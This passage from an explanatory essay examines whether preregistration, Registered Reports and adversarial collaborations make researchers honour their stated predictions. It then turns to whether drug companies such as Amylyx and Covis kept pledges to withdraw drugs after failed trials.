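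Registered Reports contain far more null results than ordinary articles, while ordinary preregistration seems to make much less difference.

However, the psychology result for ordinary preregistration is less conclusive than it looks. If the success rate for unregistered studies is 68%, the 99% confidence interval for preregistered studies runs from about 55% to 79%. The researchers also had to count the two groups differently, including only tests of registered hypotheses for preregistered studies but almost everything in the results section for the others. This probably lowered the success rate of the unregistered studies, because side results fail more often than main ones, and it may have hidden a real difference.

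Bennett and colleagues found a difference of 11 percentage points, which they call negligible because it was small on a standard measure of effect size. That seems too dismissive, since they had treated a difference of about 10 points as practically meaningful when they calculated how many articles they needed. The share of articles whose hypotheses failed completely was also almost twice as high among preregistered studies (28%, compared with 15%). Preregistering their own study didn't settle how they should describe its result.

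### Why do Registered Reports contain more null results?

The three main explanations are that authors have less freedom to adjust their analyses, that journals can't reject an article for a null result, and that the format may attract different researchers or questions.

Guaranteed publication almost certainly explains some of the gap that Scheel and colleagues found, but selective publication would have to be extreme to explain all of it. If 44 of 100 psychology studies supported their hypotheses, journals would have to publish all 44 and only about 2 of the other 56 for 96% of published studies to be successes. Selection is milder than that, at least in medicine. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* (2024) cites evidence that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. At those rates, the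 share of successes would rise from 44% of all studies to only about 62% of published ones.

The heart trials are better suited to showing the effect of flexible analysis, because large trials usually get published whatever their results. Kaplan and Irvin found publications for 88% of the trials they searched for, and an earlier review reported that 97% of the institute's large trials had been published. If registration reduced the number of positive results, it must have done so mainly by limiting what investigators could do with their data.

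But ordinary preregistration is supposed to limit this too, and van den Akker and colleagues found no drop in positive results. They suggest that Registered Reports do better because they also prevent journals from selecting positive results. Another possible explanation is enforcement, since reviewers of a Registered Report check that the authors kept to the plan, whereas someone who has only posted a plan in an archive may never be asked about it. None of these comparisons can separate the two explanations.

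The choice of format probably also explains part of the gap. A researcher who doubts a famous finding has a good reason to use a Registered Report, because the journal will publish the study even if it finds nothing. A researcher who expects a striking positive result needs that guarantee less. When O'Mahony matched articles more closely, the gap was 32 percentage points, compared with 52 in the unmatched comparison, but some of the reduction may come from counting all the hypotheses instead of just the first. Matching articles by topic also can't show how confident the researchers were.

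The null results here don't seem to come from careless work. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (2022) describes a study in which 353 researchers compared Registered Reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty.

Measuring how much each explanation contributes would require a trial that randomly assigned researchers to formats. Meanwhile, the gap between Registered Reports and ordinary preregistration is a reason to look at what a pledger's audience promises. A funder, for example, could promise not to cut a charity's grant for reporting a failed programme, much as a journal promises not to reject a paper for a null result.

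### Does a plan improve the thinking behind it?

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. In a 2020 article on whether preregistration is worthwhile, the psychologist Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued that we can learn about a theory from a statistical test only to the extent that the theory implies the hypothesis being tested. If that link is weak, choosing the test in advance doesn't strengthen it. They also saw little reason to expect that preregistering studies would lead researchers to better theories.

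The study of tired donors shows what they mean. Unless the theory specifies how tired people must be before they become less generous, the psychologist will learn little about whether it is true from either a null or a positive result, even after preregistering every detail.

*Psychology needs to get tired of winning* (2022) makes a related complaint, that psychologists pursue publishable results instead of working on problems. It argues that even if every finding could be repeated, psychologists would just be adding more unconnected results to the literature. But it considers preregistration a necessary improvement, though not a sufficient one, which is a milder position than Szollosi's.

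The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued in 2019 that the purpose of preregistration is to let other people judge how severely a study tested its prediction, meaning how likely the prediction was to fail if it was wrong. Readers can't judge this if they don't know how many analyses the researchers tried. Defenders can therefore reply that preregistration was never meant to produce good theories. I find this convincing because readers of a study based on a poor theory still need to know whether its one significant result was the only one the researchers looked for.

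Another defence of preregistration is that writing a plan makes researchers think harder, and there is some evidence of this for study design. Van den Akker and colleagues found that 55% of preregistered studies used a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs, compared with 23% of studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies also had a median of 216 participants, compared with 116 for the others. But more careful researchers may be more likely both to preregister and to recruit enough people.

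The evidence about hypotheses is more favourable to the critics. O'Mahony expected Registered Reports to state their hypotheses more clearly than ordinary articles, since reviewers had examined them in advance, but found no significant difference. One possible reason is that researchers writing ordinary articles sometimes write their hypotheses after seeing the results, when it is easy to be clear. But preregistered hypotheses do seem vague. The thesis cites a study in which agreement between people counting the hypotheses in preregistrations was as low as 14%. If readers can't agree on how many predictions a plan contains, they will struggle to agree on whether a result contradicts them.

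### Departures that nobody mentions

Researchers also don't always follow their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked the first articles to earn a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, published between 2015 and 2017. Of the articles' 38 plans, 11 were too hard to find or not detailed enough to check. Of the remaining 27 studies, 2 followed their plans completely and 1 disclosed every departure. The other 24 (89%) had at least one departure that the authors had not fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants.

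Many of the departures were probably innocent. When Claesen and colleagues contacted the authors, some said that reviewers had asked for changes. Others said they had left out details they considered trivial, such as removing duplicate responses from the same computer. Researchers can also be right to depart from a plan that turns out to be flawed, but they should tell the reader. One team had planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and said so in the article.

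When it was unclear whether researchers had followed their plan, Claesen and colleagues assumed they had, so vague plans were more likely than precise ones to be counted as followed. Claesen and colleagues acknowledge that this was unfair to researchers who had been specific.

Larger studies have found similar problems. In *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (2023), van den Akker's team compared the hypotheses in 459 preregistrations with those in the published articles. They found that 52% of the studies left out at least one registered hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. In sports science, Bennett and colleagues found that 93 of 134 preregistered articles with a hypothesis (69%) had registered a different one or none.

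These figures don't show whether researchers departed from their plans to avoid bad news. Medicine has better evidence, from studies of outcome switching, in which a trial reports different outcomes from those it registered. A 2015 review found that, in the typical study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in their primary outcome. In half the trials where researchers could check the effect on statistical significance, the switch favoured a significant result. The true proportion may be higher, because they often couldn't see all the outcomes a trial had measured.

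### What happened when someone checked

The figures from that review appear in *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), which reports what happened when an Oxford-based team pointed out switched outcomes as soon as trials were published. The team read every trial that appeared in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015, compared each article with the plan from before the trial began, and wrote to the journal whenever the two didn't match.

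All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT allows researchers to change their outcomes during a trial if they declare and explain the change in the article. The team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of 67 trials (87%). Some were minor, but the articles correctly reported only 76% of the registered primary outcomes as primary outcomes.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all of theirs online, and *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter.

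Endorsing CONSORT was a kind of public promise, and the editors' replies resemble the defences Tetlock's experts used after failed forecasts. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* said they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. They and the editors of *JAMA* also said there wasn't space to report every outcome, although articles in the two journals added an average of about three and four undeclared outcomes per trial, respectively. The editors of *Annals* wrote that specifying outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship", because early plans can be wrong. That is true, but CONSORT already allows for changes, and the complaint was that authors had not declared them.

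The trials' authors replied to most of the published letters. Goldacre and colleagues analysed the 20 replies in a companion paper and judged that nearly all contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some authors said the discrepancies did not affect their main results, or that they had not meant to manipulate anything. Others stressed how hard trials are to run, and one team found it "difficult to appreciate" the project's focus on the negative.

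Goldacre and colleagues were judging a dispute they had taken part in, so their verdict on the replies needs some caution. Their count of discrepancies is easier to trust, because they published all their working and knew of only two mistakes among 756 discrepancies, but people can reasonably disagree about what to count. One team of authors objected that COMPare had treated the same symptoms, measured at several points in time, as separate outcomes, which led it to count 21 undeclared outcomes in their trial.

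### Who compares the promise with the result?

The editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* also said that any interested reader could compare a trial's plan with its published results. A public record does let readers detect a broken promise this way, but very few will make the comparison, which took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

With Registered Reports, part of the reviewers' job is to check the finished article against the plan. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* (2024) points out that reviewers see both, which makes departures from the plan easier to spot than with ordinary preregistration. An acceptance pledge could likewise name someone to compare the promise with what the pledger later did, and set a date for the comparison.

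The person who checks also needs a way to publish what they find. COMPare sent its letters to the journals it was criticising, and those journals decided whether to print them. The team could publish its findings without the journals' agreement only because it had its own website.

Disclosing a change helps less with a promise to act than with a preregistered study. Readers who know that researchers changed their analysis can take this into account when they judge the result. But if a company admits that it moved the threshold for withdrawing a drug after seeing the trial results, patients are still taking a drug that it promised to withdraw.

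## What happens when opponents agree on the test in advance?

Most readers have no reason to spend hours comparing a study's plan with the published article, but a researcher's opponents do. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and each write down their predictions before seeing the data.

### A protocol for opponents

The best-known instructions are in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Kahneman wrote the original version, and the three adapted it after a collaboration that had not gone smoothly.

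Under the protocol, someone tempted to write a critique of a rival's work, or to run an experiment refuting it, proposes joint research instead. If the disagreement is deep, they ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter. The two opponents plan a first study together, and each tries to name results that would change their mind, at least to some extent. They also say how they would interpret a result that went against them, and the arbiter writes this down so that nobody can misremember it. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study must include a replication that both sides accept.

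The opponents accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. After seeing the results, each side may propose another experiment. They again plan it jointly, and the arbiter settles disputes.

The remaining steps concern publication. Everyone agrees beforehand to sign a single article. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the shared conclusions, and opponents who still disagree add separate discussions of a fixed length. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one of the opponents if the other stops cooperating. The work should be done quickly and to deadlines, because delay leads to conflict. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and warns the journal's editors that major revisions may be impossible.

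The opponents agree in advance that the first study won't settle their dispute. Kahneman had learned from his experiments with Treisman that the loser will find an explanation for the result whatever was agreed. Under the protocol, the loser has to test that explanation in a new experiment, which may not support it. The arbiter's control of the data is a stricter constraint, because an opponent who refuses to believe a result still can't prevent its publication.

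### Kahneman and Hertwig

Mellers and colleagues were arguing about a famous puzzle in which people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judge her more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people make the mistake because Linda resembles their idea of a feminist bank teller.

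Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording partly caused the mistake. In some versions, people estimated how many women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists". They might have read this as the bank tellers plus the feminists, just as "friends and colleagues" can mean two groups. He proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is harder to misread. Kahneman accepted the new phrase as a fair test but predicted that people would still make the mistake.

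Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each student estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. In the first and third experiments, students also made estimates for unrelated "filler" descriptions, such as high school teachers. The table gives the average estimates.

| Description | Experiment 1 (one filler) | Experiment 2 (no filler) | Experiment 3 (five fillers) |
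|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman's view, since the new phrase produced the mistake just as often as the old one. Each of them then asked for an extra experiment, and each result supported the person who had asked for it. Hertwig proposed removing the filler, and the mistake disappeared with his phrase. Kahneman proposed adding more fillers and asking students to rank the descriptions first, and the mistake came back.

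Both had also agreed that the phrase "bank tellers who are feminists" would prevent the mistake, but it didn't in the first experiment. Participants in that experiment made no such mistakes about a second character, James, whatever the wording.

Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the mistake and had mattered less in the first and third experiments. Kahneman admitted that the second experiment had completely surprised him and that people could sometimes overcome the error. But he also wrote that the first and third experiments had conclusively ruled out Hertwig's explanation, while Hertwig thought it accounted well for the second.

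Twenty years later, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 participants in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, the replication found the mistake for Linda but not for James, and no support for Hertwig's explanation. That counts in Kahneman's favour, although his account does not predict the difference between Linda and James.

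Kahneman recalled that the collaboration was sometimes unpleasant, because both men wanted to win and neither fully trusted the other. All three of his experimental collaborations produced messy results that contradicted predictions from both sides. This disappointed him at first, but he came to think it was a good sign. Researchers working alone tend to choose experiments that suit their theory, often without noticing, while an opponent pushes for experiments that might count against it.

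### An earlier success

Mellers and colleagues believed their method was new. Edwin Locke told them he had taken part in something similar in 1988, and they apologised in an *Erratum* (2001).

Locke mediated between two researchers who disagreed about whether letting people help set their goals at work affected their commitment or performance. Gary Latham had found that it made little difference, while Miriam Erez had found that it mattered. *It Was Science at Its Best*, a column from SIOP, a society for workplace psychologists, describes how the two went through each other's studies with Locke, looking for differences in procedure.

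Some of these differences had never appeared in the published articles. Latham's experimenters thanked people for taking part and told them that the goal was difficult but attainable. Erez's experimenters simply told them what score to reach. Latham and Erez designed four experiments together and found that this difference in instructions was the main reason for their conflicting results. When an experimenter explained an assigned goal in a supportive way, it worked as well as a goal that people had helped to set. A few other details contributed, such as asking people to choose their own goal and then replacing it.

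They did not resolve everything, and each ended the article with a separate commentary, but they agreed on much more than Kahneman and Hertwig did. This is probably partly because they were trying to find out why two sets of experiments had produced different results. Both sets could be sound, so neither researcher had to disown earlier work. Someone who pledges to accept a finding that their theory is false, or that their product doesn't work, has no such comfortable way to agree.

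### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate project was a much larger test, and its participants had more to lose. It set out to compare two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience.

Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed global neuronal workspace theory. They hold that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central. Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed integrated information theory. They identify consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and they think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

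In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested what each theory's proponents said about brain areas, because the core of each theory is hard to test. They acknowledge that the proponents could therefore respond to bad results by revising their claims about the brain and keeping the core theory.

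*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out which results would support, challenge or refute each theory. The theorists endorsed the predictions before anyone collected the data. Some failed predictions would count less against a theory than others, because they might reflect the limits of the methods.

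In the experiment, 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letter shapes, each shown on a screen for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Researchers recorded brain activity with MRI scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 people with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

The theories were tested on three main predictions. A theory would pass the first test only if researchers could tell, from activity in the part of the brain it specified, both what kind of thing a person was seeing and which way it was facing. This test was not critical for integrated information theory. For the second, workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, while integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back would last as long as the picture did.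 The third concerned which areas would synchronise their activity.

| Question | Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the information about what a person sees? | Workspace | The front carries both category and orientation | Category yes, orientation mostly no |
| | Integrated information | The back carries the most, and the front adds nothing | Yes |
| How long does the activity last? | Workspace | A burst at the start and another at the end | Only the burst at the start |
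| | Integrated information | As long as the picture is visible | Yes for category, no for orientation |
| Which areas synchronise? | Workspace | The front and areas that recognise faces or objects, briefly | Not on the registered measure, but yes on an exploratory one |
| | Integrated information | Early visual areas and areas that recognise faces or objects, throughout | No, only briefly |

The missing burst was the worst result for workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis. A looser, exploratory analysis found one electrode that did, but its bursts came too early. The method could detect such a pattern, because it found one at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. People also plainly noticed when a picture vanished, so according to the theory, the workspace should have registered the change.

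The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony. The theory's success on duration was modest, since only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long a picture was visible. A theory could pass if the predicted pattern appeared for any one feature, a rule that Ferrante and colleagues themselves call lenient.

### How the theorists responded

The proponents of integrated information theory said that the results supported their first two predictions but conceded that the third had not held up. To explain this, they pointed out that the patients had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. They also complained that the analysts had relaxed the registered rule for choosing electrodes, which admitted only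 those with lasting activity.

The complaint about coverage is fair, and Ferrante and colleagues make the same point. They also report similar results when they used only electrodes that had responded to the pictures. That answers part of the complaint about selection, though an electrode can respond without staying active. The suggestion about frequencies could be right, but it is more like the explanations Kahneman described, since nobody had proposed it as a prediction beforehand.

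Defenders of the rival theory published a reply, *GNW theoretical framework*, which lists several predictions that the data confirmed, including the burst of activity when a picture appeared. It argues that the experiment could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because every picture was clearly visible. This is true, but both sides knew it when they endorsed the design. They had planned a second experiment to make that comparison, in which people would fail to notice some of the pictures. The argument is a good reason not to abandon the theory on this evidence alone, but it doesn't explain why the second burst was missing.

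The protocol was also somewhat ambiguous on that point. In most places Melloni and colleagues state that workspace theory predicts activity when a picture appears and when it vanishes, but in one passage they write that it predicts activity after the picture appears "and possibly also during stimulus offset". A defender could cite that "possibly" to argue that the theory never firmly predicted activity at offset, even though the criteria for failure did not include the qualification.

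Dehaene does not seem to have changed his mind. The slides for his 2026 course at the Collège de France, *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?* (Dehaene, 2026), still list among the theory's main predictions that workspace activity, including in prefrontal neurons, should contain a complete code for whatever a person is conscious of. Cogitate found little sign in prefrontal cortex of the orientation of what a person saw, and none of which particular face or object it was. He may have reason to doubt that this refutes the prediction, because the project did not record single neurons, which might carry information that its methods missed.

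The New York Times (2025) reported that 124 other experts signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and arguing that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". Hakwan Lau, who helped write the letter, had reviewed the Cogitate paper and has a theory of his own. He told the newspaper that, as far as he could tell, the results hadn't "done anything to the theories".

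One participant, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, did concede a bet in public. In 1998 he bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. He paid up in 2023, and Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* links his concession to the Cogitate results. The bet had a deadline and cost him little. He also had to admit only that the field had not settled the question, and could still believe that the theory he supports, integrated information theory, would turn out to be right.

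A separate joint test of the two theories, in monkeys and mice, was already under way when the 2025 results appeared. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published the plan in February 2026 as *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Its authors include Koch, Tononi and Lionel Naccache, who has worked on workspace theory with Dehaene for decades. In animals, researchers can record single neurons and cover the visual areas more densely, so the experiments could show whether some of the explanations for the 2025 results were correct. Mellers and colleagues recommend a different kind of second round, in which each side proposes a further experiment after seeing the first results.

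### Believers and sceptics test precognition

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported evidence that people can sense the future. In one experiment, participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid an erotic picture, and a computer chose the picture's position only after each guess. They guessed correctly 53.1% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%.

The Transparent Psi Project, led by Zoltan Kekecs, repeated this experiment as a Registered Report. A panel of believers and sceptics agreed on the design and on what each possible result would mean. To guard against suspicions of fraud or error, the team sent the data directly to a public archive as participants produced them, and outside auditors monitored the work.

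The results appeared in 2023. Participants made nearly 38,000 guesses and were right 49.89% of the time. With that many guesses, luck alone usually produces a figure within about half a percentage point of 50%, so the team would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as Bem's.

The published evaluation mostly assessed whether the safeguards were practical and useful, so it gives little evidence of whether the believers on the panel changed their minds. They didn't necessarily have to, because someone can accept that this experiment found nothing and still believe in precognition on other grounds, such as different experiments or personal experience. Agreeing on what a result means for one claim doesn't settle how much it should change a broader belief. The project could have measured any change in belief by asking every panel member, before and after the experiment, how likely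 they thought it was that precognition exists.

### When the original authors approve a replication

Researchers who repeat someone else's study often ask the original authors to review the plan. The authors can then correct mistakes in it, and should find it harder to dismiss a failed replication afterwards.

In 2020 Charles Ebersole and a large team published *Many Labs 5*, which tested whether peer review of a study's plan before data collection helps failed findings replicate. They chose ten replications from an earlier psychology project. The original authors had raised concerns about all ten designs before the data came in, and only one replication had produced a significant effect. Critics of the project argued that the replicators should have listened. Ebersole's team revised the plans, submitted them for formal peer review, and ran both the old and the new versions in several laboratories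 each.

The revisions made almost no difference. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised plans and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. The authors' objections may have been reasonable, and a better design might have reproduced a particular effect. But the results are strong evidence against poor design as a general explanation for why these studies failed.

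Researchers can still find fault with a replication after it fails to reproduce their result. In 1988 Fritz Strack and two colleagues reported that people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which makes the face smile, than while holding it between their lips. Strack supplied his original materials for a replication, which 17 laboratories carried out in 2016. The difference in ratings was 0.82 points on a ten-point scale in the original study and 0.03 in the replication.

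Strack objected that the laboratories had pointed a video camera at participants, which might have made them self-conscious, and that psychology students might have heard of the study. Another team tested the camera objection and found the effect only when there was no camera, which gave the objection some support. Supporters and critics then ran a joint study of 3,878 people in 19 countries. They found that deliberately smiling, or copying a smiling face, made people feel somewhat happier, but the evidence that holding a pen in the mouth did so was inconclusive. The results supported the broad idea, but in a weaker form than many readers of the original study would have expected.

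Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs had a similar dispute over ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. In 2016 a replication with more than 2,000 participants in 23 laboratories found an effect close to zero. The organisers had consulted Baumeister about the procedure. He and Vohs replied that the organisers had rejected other tasks they suggested, and that the chosen task left out a step needed to make it demanding.

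Vohs then led her own replication, using procedures designed to avoid such problems. In 2021 her team reported results from 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. The effect was again tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations, and in the team's planned analysis the data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was a modest one. An exploratory analysis that included the people they had planned to exclude found a small but significant effect, so supporters of the effect still had some evidence to cite. But Vohs had tested her objection in a study that could go against her, and she published the unfavourable result.

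Kahneman also had to respond to failed replications, though of other people's work. He had written a chapter praising experiments in which reminding people of old age supposedly made them walk more slowly. When those and similar findings failed to replicate, he accepted that the evidence was bad and publicly retracted the chapter. By his account, the researchers who ran the studies did not change their minds. But Kahneman also kept the view of the mind that the findings had helped him defend, and he could not think of any important opinion he had given up as a result of the failures.

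### How often do opponents concede?

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 researchers who had taken part in 18 of these projects. Twenty-nine researchers from 13 projects replied, including three who had been arbiters.

About 34% of respondents (roughly ten people) said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% (roughly seven) said that nobody had, and 41% (roughly twelve) gave an answer that the researchers classed as complicated. Some of the complicated answers described each side learning when its own theory applied. One person objected to the question, saying that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science.

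Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent. Many thought the results had favoured their own side, and five complained that their opponent had not changed enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted a thorough defeat.

Some of this is probably motivated reasoning. If two opponents both say that the same results favour them, at least one is mistaken. But the survey often did not get replies from both opponents, and winners may have been more willing to reply. The results may also have been too mixed to justify conceding. One arbiter who had worked on several projects reported never seeing anyone change their mind entirely, but added that the results had not warranted it.

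Suppose a joint experiment produces a result that is one and a half times as likely under one theory as under its rival. A supporter of the rival theory who was 80% sure of it should now be about 73% sure. That person would be right not to concede, and might well describe the outcome as complicated. Telling stubbornness from reasonable caution would require asking the opponents for probabilities before and after the study, as McDiarmid did with psychologists. Isch and colleagues recommend surveying people before and after, because their own study relied on what participants remembered and chose to report.

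The survey probably makes these projects look more harmonious than they are, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, and nobody who had abandoned one took part. Of the 29 respondents, 27 would do it again, though nine of them only in the right circumstances. None rated the quality of the work below that of their other research.

### Changed minds or better evidence?

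Adversarial collaboration has a poor record of getting opponents to admit defeat. Kahneman came to expect this, and thought even successful projects would change few minds. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who welcomed the Cogitate results, told The New York Times that the best we can hope for is that "other people may change their minds".

Some evidence suggests that other people do change their minds. McDiarmid's psychologists, most of whom were judging findings that weren't their own, changed their beliefs by more than half as much as Bayes' rule prescribed when a replication went badly. An adversarial collaboration should be easier for onlookers to interpret than an ordinary study, because both sides have agreed that the test is fair and said what they expect. If one side later calls the test unfair, readers can see that the objection is new. But nobody seems to have measured whether readers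 learn more from these studies than from others, and Lau's impression of the field suggests that even a large adversarial collaboration can leave the debate much as it was.

Opponents also narrow their claims, as Hertwig did when he accepted that wording was only part of the explanation. The evidence often supports this, since many theories in psychology hold only under some conditions. But a theorist can also avoid ever conceding by adding an exception after each failure, and will eventually be defending a claim that applies to almost nothing. A narrower claim is useful if it makes a new prediction that could fail. Strack's point about the camera made one, and so does the claim that denser electrodes will reveal the missing synchrony.

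Agreeing on a test in advance seems to lead opponents to make limited admissions about unwelcome results. The proponents of integrated information theory said plainly that their third prediction had failed, and Kahneman admitted that Hertwig's experiment had surprised him. In both cases, anyone could compare a written prediction with the result. Neither Kahneman nor the proponents gave up a theory, but they had not promised to.

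This may be good enough for science, because colleagues and students can move on to better ideas even if a theorist never concedes. It is less reassuring when the person who won't concede also makes the decision. A drug company can keep selling a failed drug after everyone else has stopped believing in it, unless its promise or a regulator makes it stop.

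## Do companies and charities keep pledges to act on a failed trial?

In March 2022 Amylyx asked the FDA's outside advisers to support its ALS drug based on one completed trial with 137 patients. The trial had met its primary endpoint, but FDA reviewers did not find it very persuasive, and the advisers voted six to four that the company had not shown the drug to be effective. A much larger trial, PHOENIX, was under way but would not have results until 2024.

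The FDA called the advisers back in September to consider new analyses. The transcript, FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022), shows that Billy Dunn, who directed the agency's neuroscience office, opened with an unusual request. He asked Amylyx's two chief executives to tell the committee whether they would voluntarily withdraw the drug if PHOENIX failed. Canada had already approved the drug on condition that PHOENIX succeeded, and Amylyx had publicly accepted that condition. Dunn said this should make it easy for the company to say something similar in the United States.

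One of them, Justin Klee, answered straight away. "If PHOENIX is not successful, we will do what is right for patients," he said, "which includes voluntarily removing the product from the market."

Klee's answer to Dunn's yes-or-no question sounded like a yes, and Medical Xpress (2022) reported simply that the company would withdraw its drug. But his word "includes" could mean either that withdrawal was certain or that it was one of the options. A promise to stop selling the drug within 30 days of PHOENIX missing its primary endpoint would have avoided this ambiguity.

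The advisers then voted seven to two for approval. According to Citeline's *Second Time's The Charm*, members who switched sides cited the company's statement among their reasons. But in the transcript, only one of the seven, the neurologist Bryan Traynor, mentioned it when explaining his vote. He added that the FDA could withdraw the drug itself if the company didn't. Caleb Alexander, who voted no, thought the agency was making withdrawal sound too easy, and wasn't sure it had ever forced a product off the market.

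The FDA approved the drug, but the PHOENIX trial failed in March 2024. The drug did no better than a placebo among the 664 participants (p = 0.667). Amylyx did not immediately commit to withdrawing it. On 4 April, the company announced that new patients could no longer get the drug, and that existing patients in the United States and Canada could keep taking it for free. *ALS Patients Lose Another Treatment Option* (Storey, 2024) described this as fulfilling the 2022 promise.

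Keeping its promise cost Amylyx its only revenue from sales, as Scrip's *Amylyx Resets As A Clinical-Stage Company, Withdrawing Relyvrio* reported, and the company cut 70% of its staff.

The company did continue developing the same drug for two other diseases, Wolfram syndrome and progressive supranuclear palsy, which Klee's promise had not mentioned.

### Would Amylyx have withdrawn the drug anyway?

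The trial failed so clearly that Amylyx had few grounds for argument. If the drug had seemed to help one group of patients, the company could have claimed that keeping it on sale was "right for patients".

Insurers might also have stopped paying for a drug that didn't work. The North Carolina Medical Society told doctors that the state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, was ending coverage because of the withdrawal. So at least one insurer was still paying when Amylyx withdrew the drug, though insurers had less than a month to react to the trial. Patients might have stopped taking the drug too, as Mark Weston, the committee's patient representative, had predicted in 2022. If sales were going to collapse anyway, Amylyx gave up less than its earlier revenue suggests.

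Regulators had more power in Canada than in the United States, because the Canadian approval depended on PHOENIX. The FDA had granted ordinary approval, which it could still withdraw if new evidence undermined the case for the drug, but Alexander had doubted the agency would do so. Pharmaceutical Technology quotes the two chief executives as saying the trial results and their discussions with regulators informed the decision.

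Amylyx also had a reputation to protect. It planned to start testing another ALS drug in people later in 2024, for which it would need volunteers from the same patient community and, eventually, approval from the same agency. Ignoring the trial would have damaged those relationships even if Klee had promised nothing, but his promise made it harder to ask for more time.

The failed trial and the loss of Canadian approval would probably have led to the drug's withdrawal eventually, so the pledge is more likely to have affected the timing. Other companies' behaviour after failed trials gives some idea of how long Amylyx might have waited without the pledge.

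Keeping the promise did not undo the consequences of the approval. Pharmaceutical Executive (2024) quotes a critic who complained that patients and insurers had needlessly spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug without good evidence. A pledge can do harm even when the company keeps it, because a promise to withdraw a drug later can make it easier to approve the drug now, and if the drug then fails, the company keeps what it earned in between. Traynor weighed this risk and still thought a three-year delay would be worse for people with a fatal disease, which was a reasonable view in 2022.

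### Makena

The makers of Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, took much longer to give up the drug. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011, based on a trial of 463 women, and required the company to run a confirmatory trial. That trial found no benefit, and in October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval.

Covis Pharma, which owned the drug, requested a hearing, and the FDA held it in October 2022. Covis argued that Makena might still help women at the highest risk of giving birth early. According to JD Supra, the company made counter-proposals to limit the drug to those women and to run a new randomised trial in them and an observational study. The advisory committee voted overwhelmingly against the company.

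Covis then offered to withdraw Makena, about four years after the trial had failed, but asked for 21 weeks to wind down sales, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. A Covis executive said the company still stood by the drug's benefits. In April 2023 the FDA ordered Makena off the market immediately (Fortune, 2023).

Covis could have been right about high-risk women, and a new trial would have tested its argument. But a company can usually find some group of patients in whom a failed drug looks better, and Covis wanted to keep selling Makena while it investigated. Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey* reports a price of $855 per weekly injection and cites an estimate that more than 310,000 women received the drug during its 12 years on sale.

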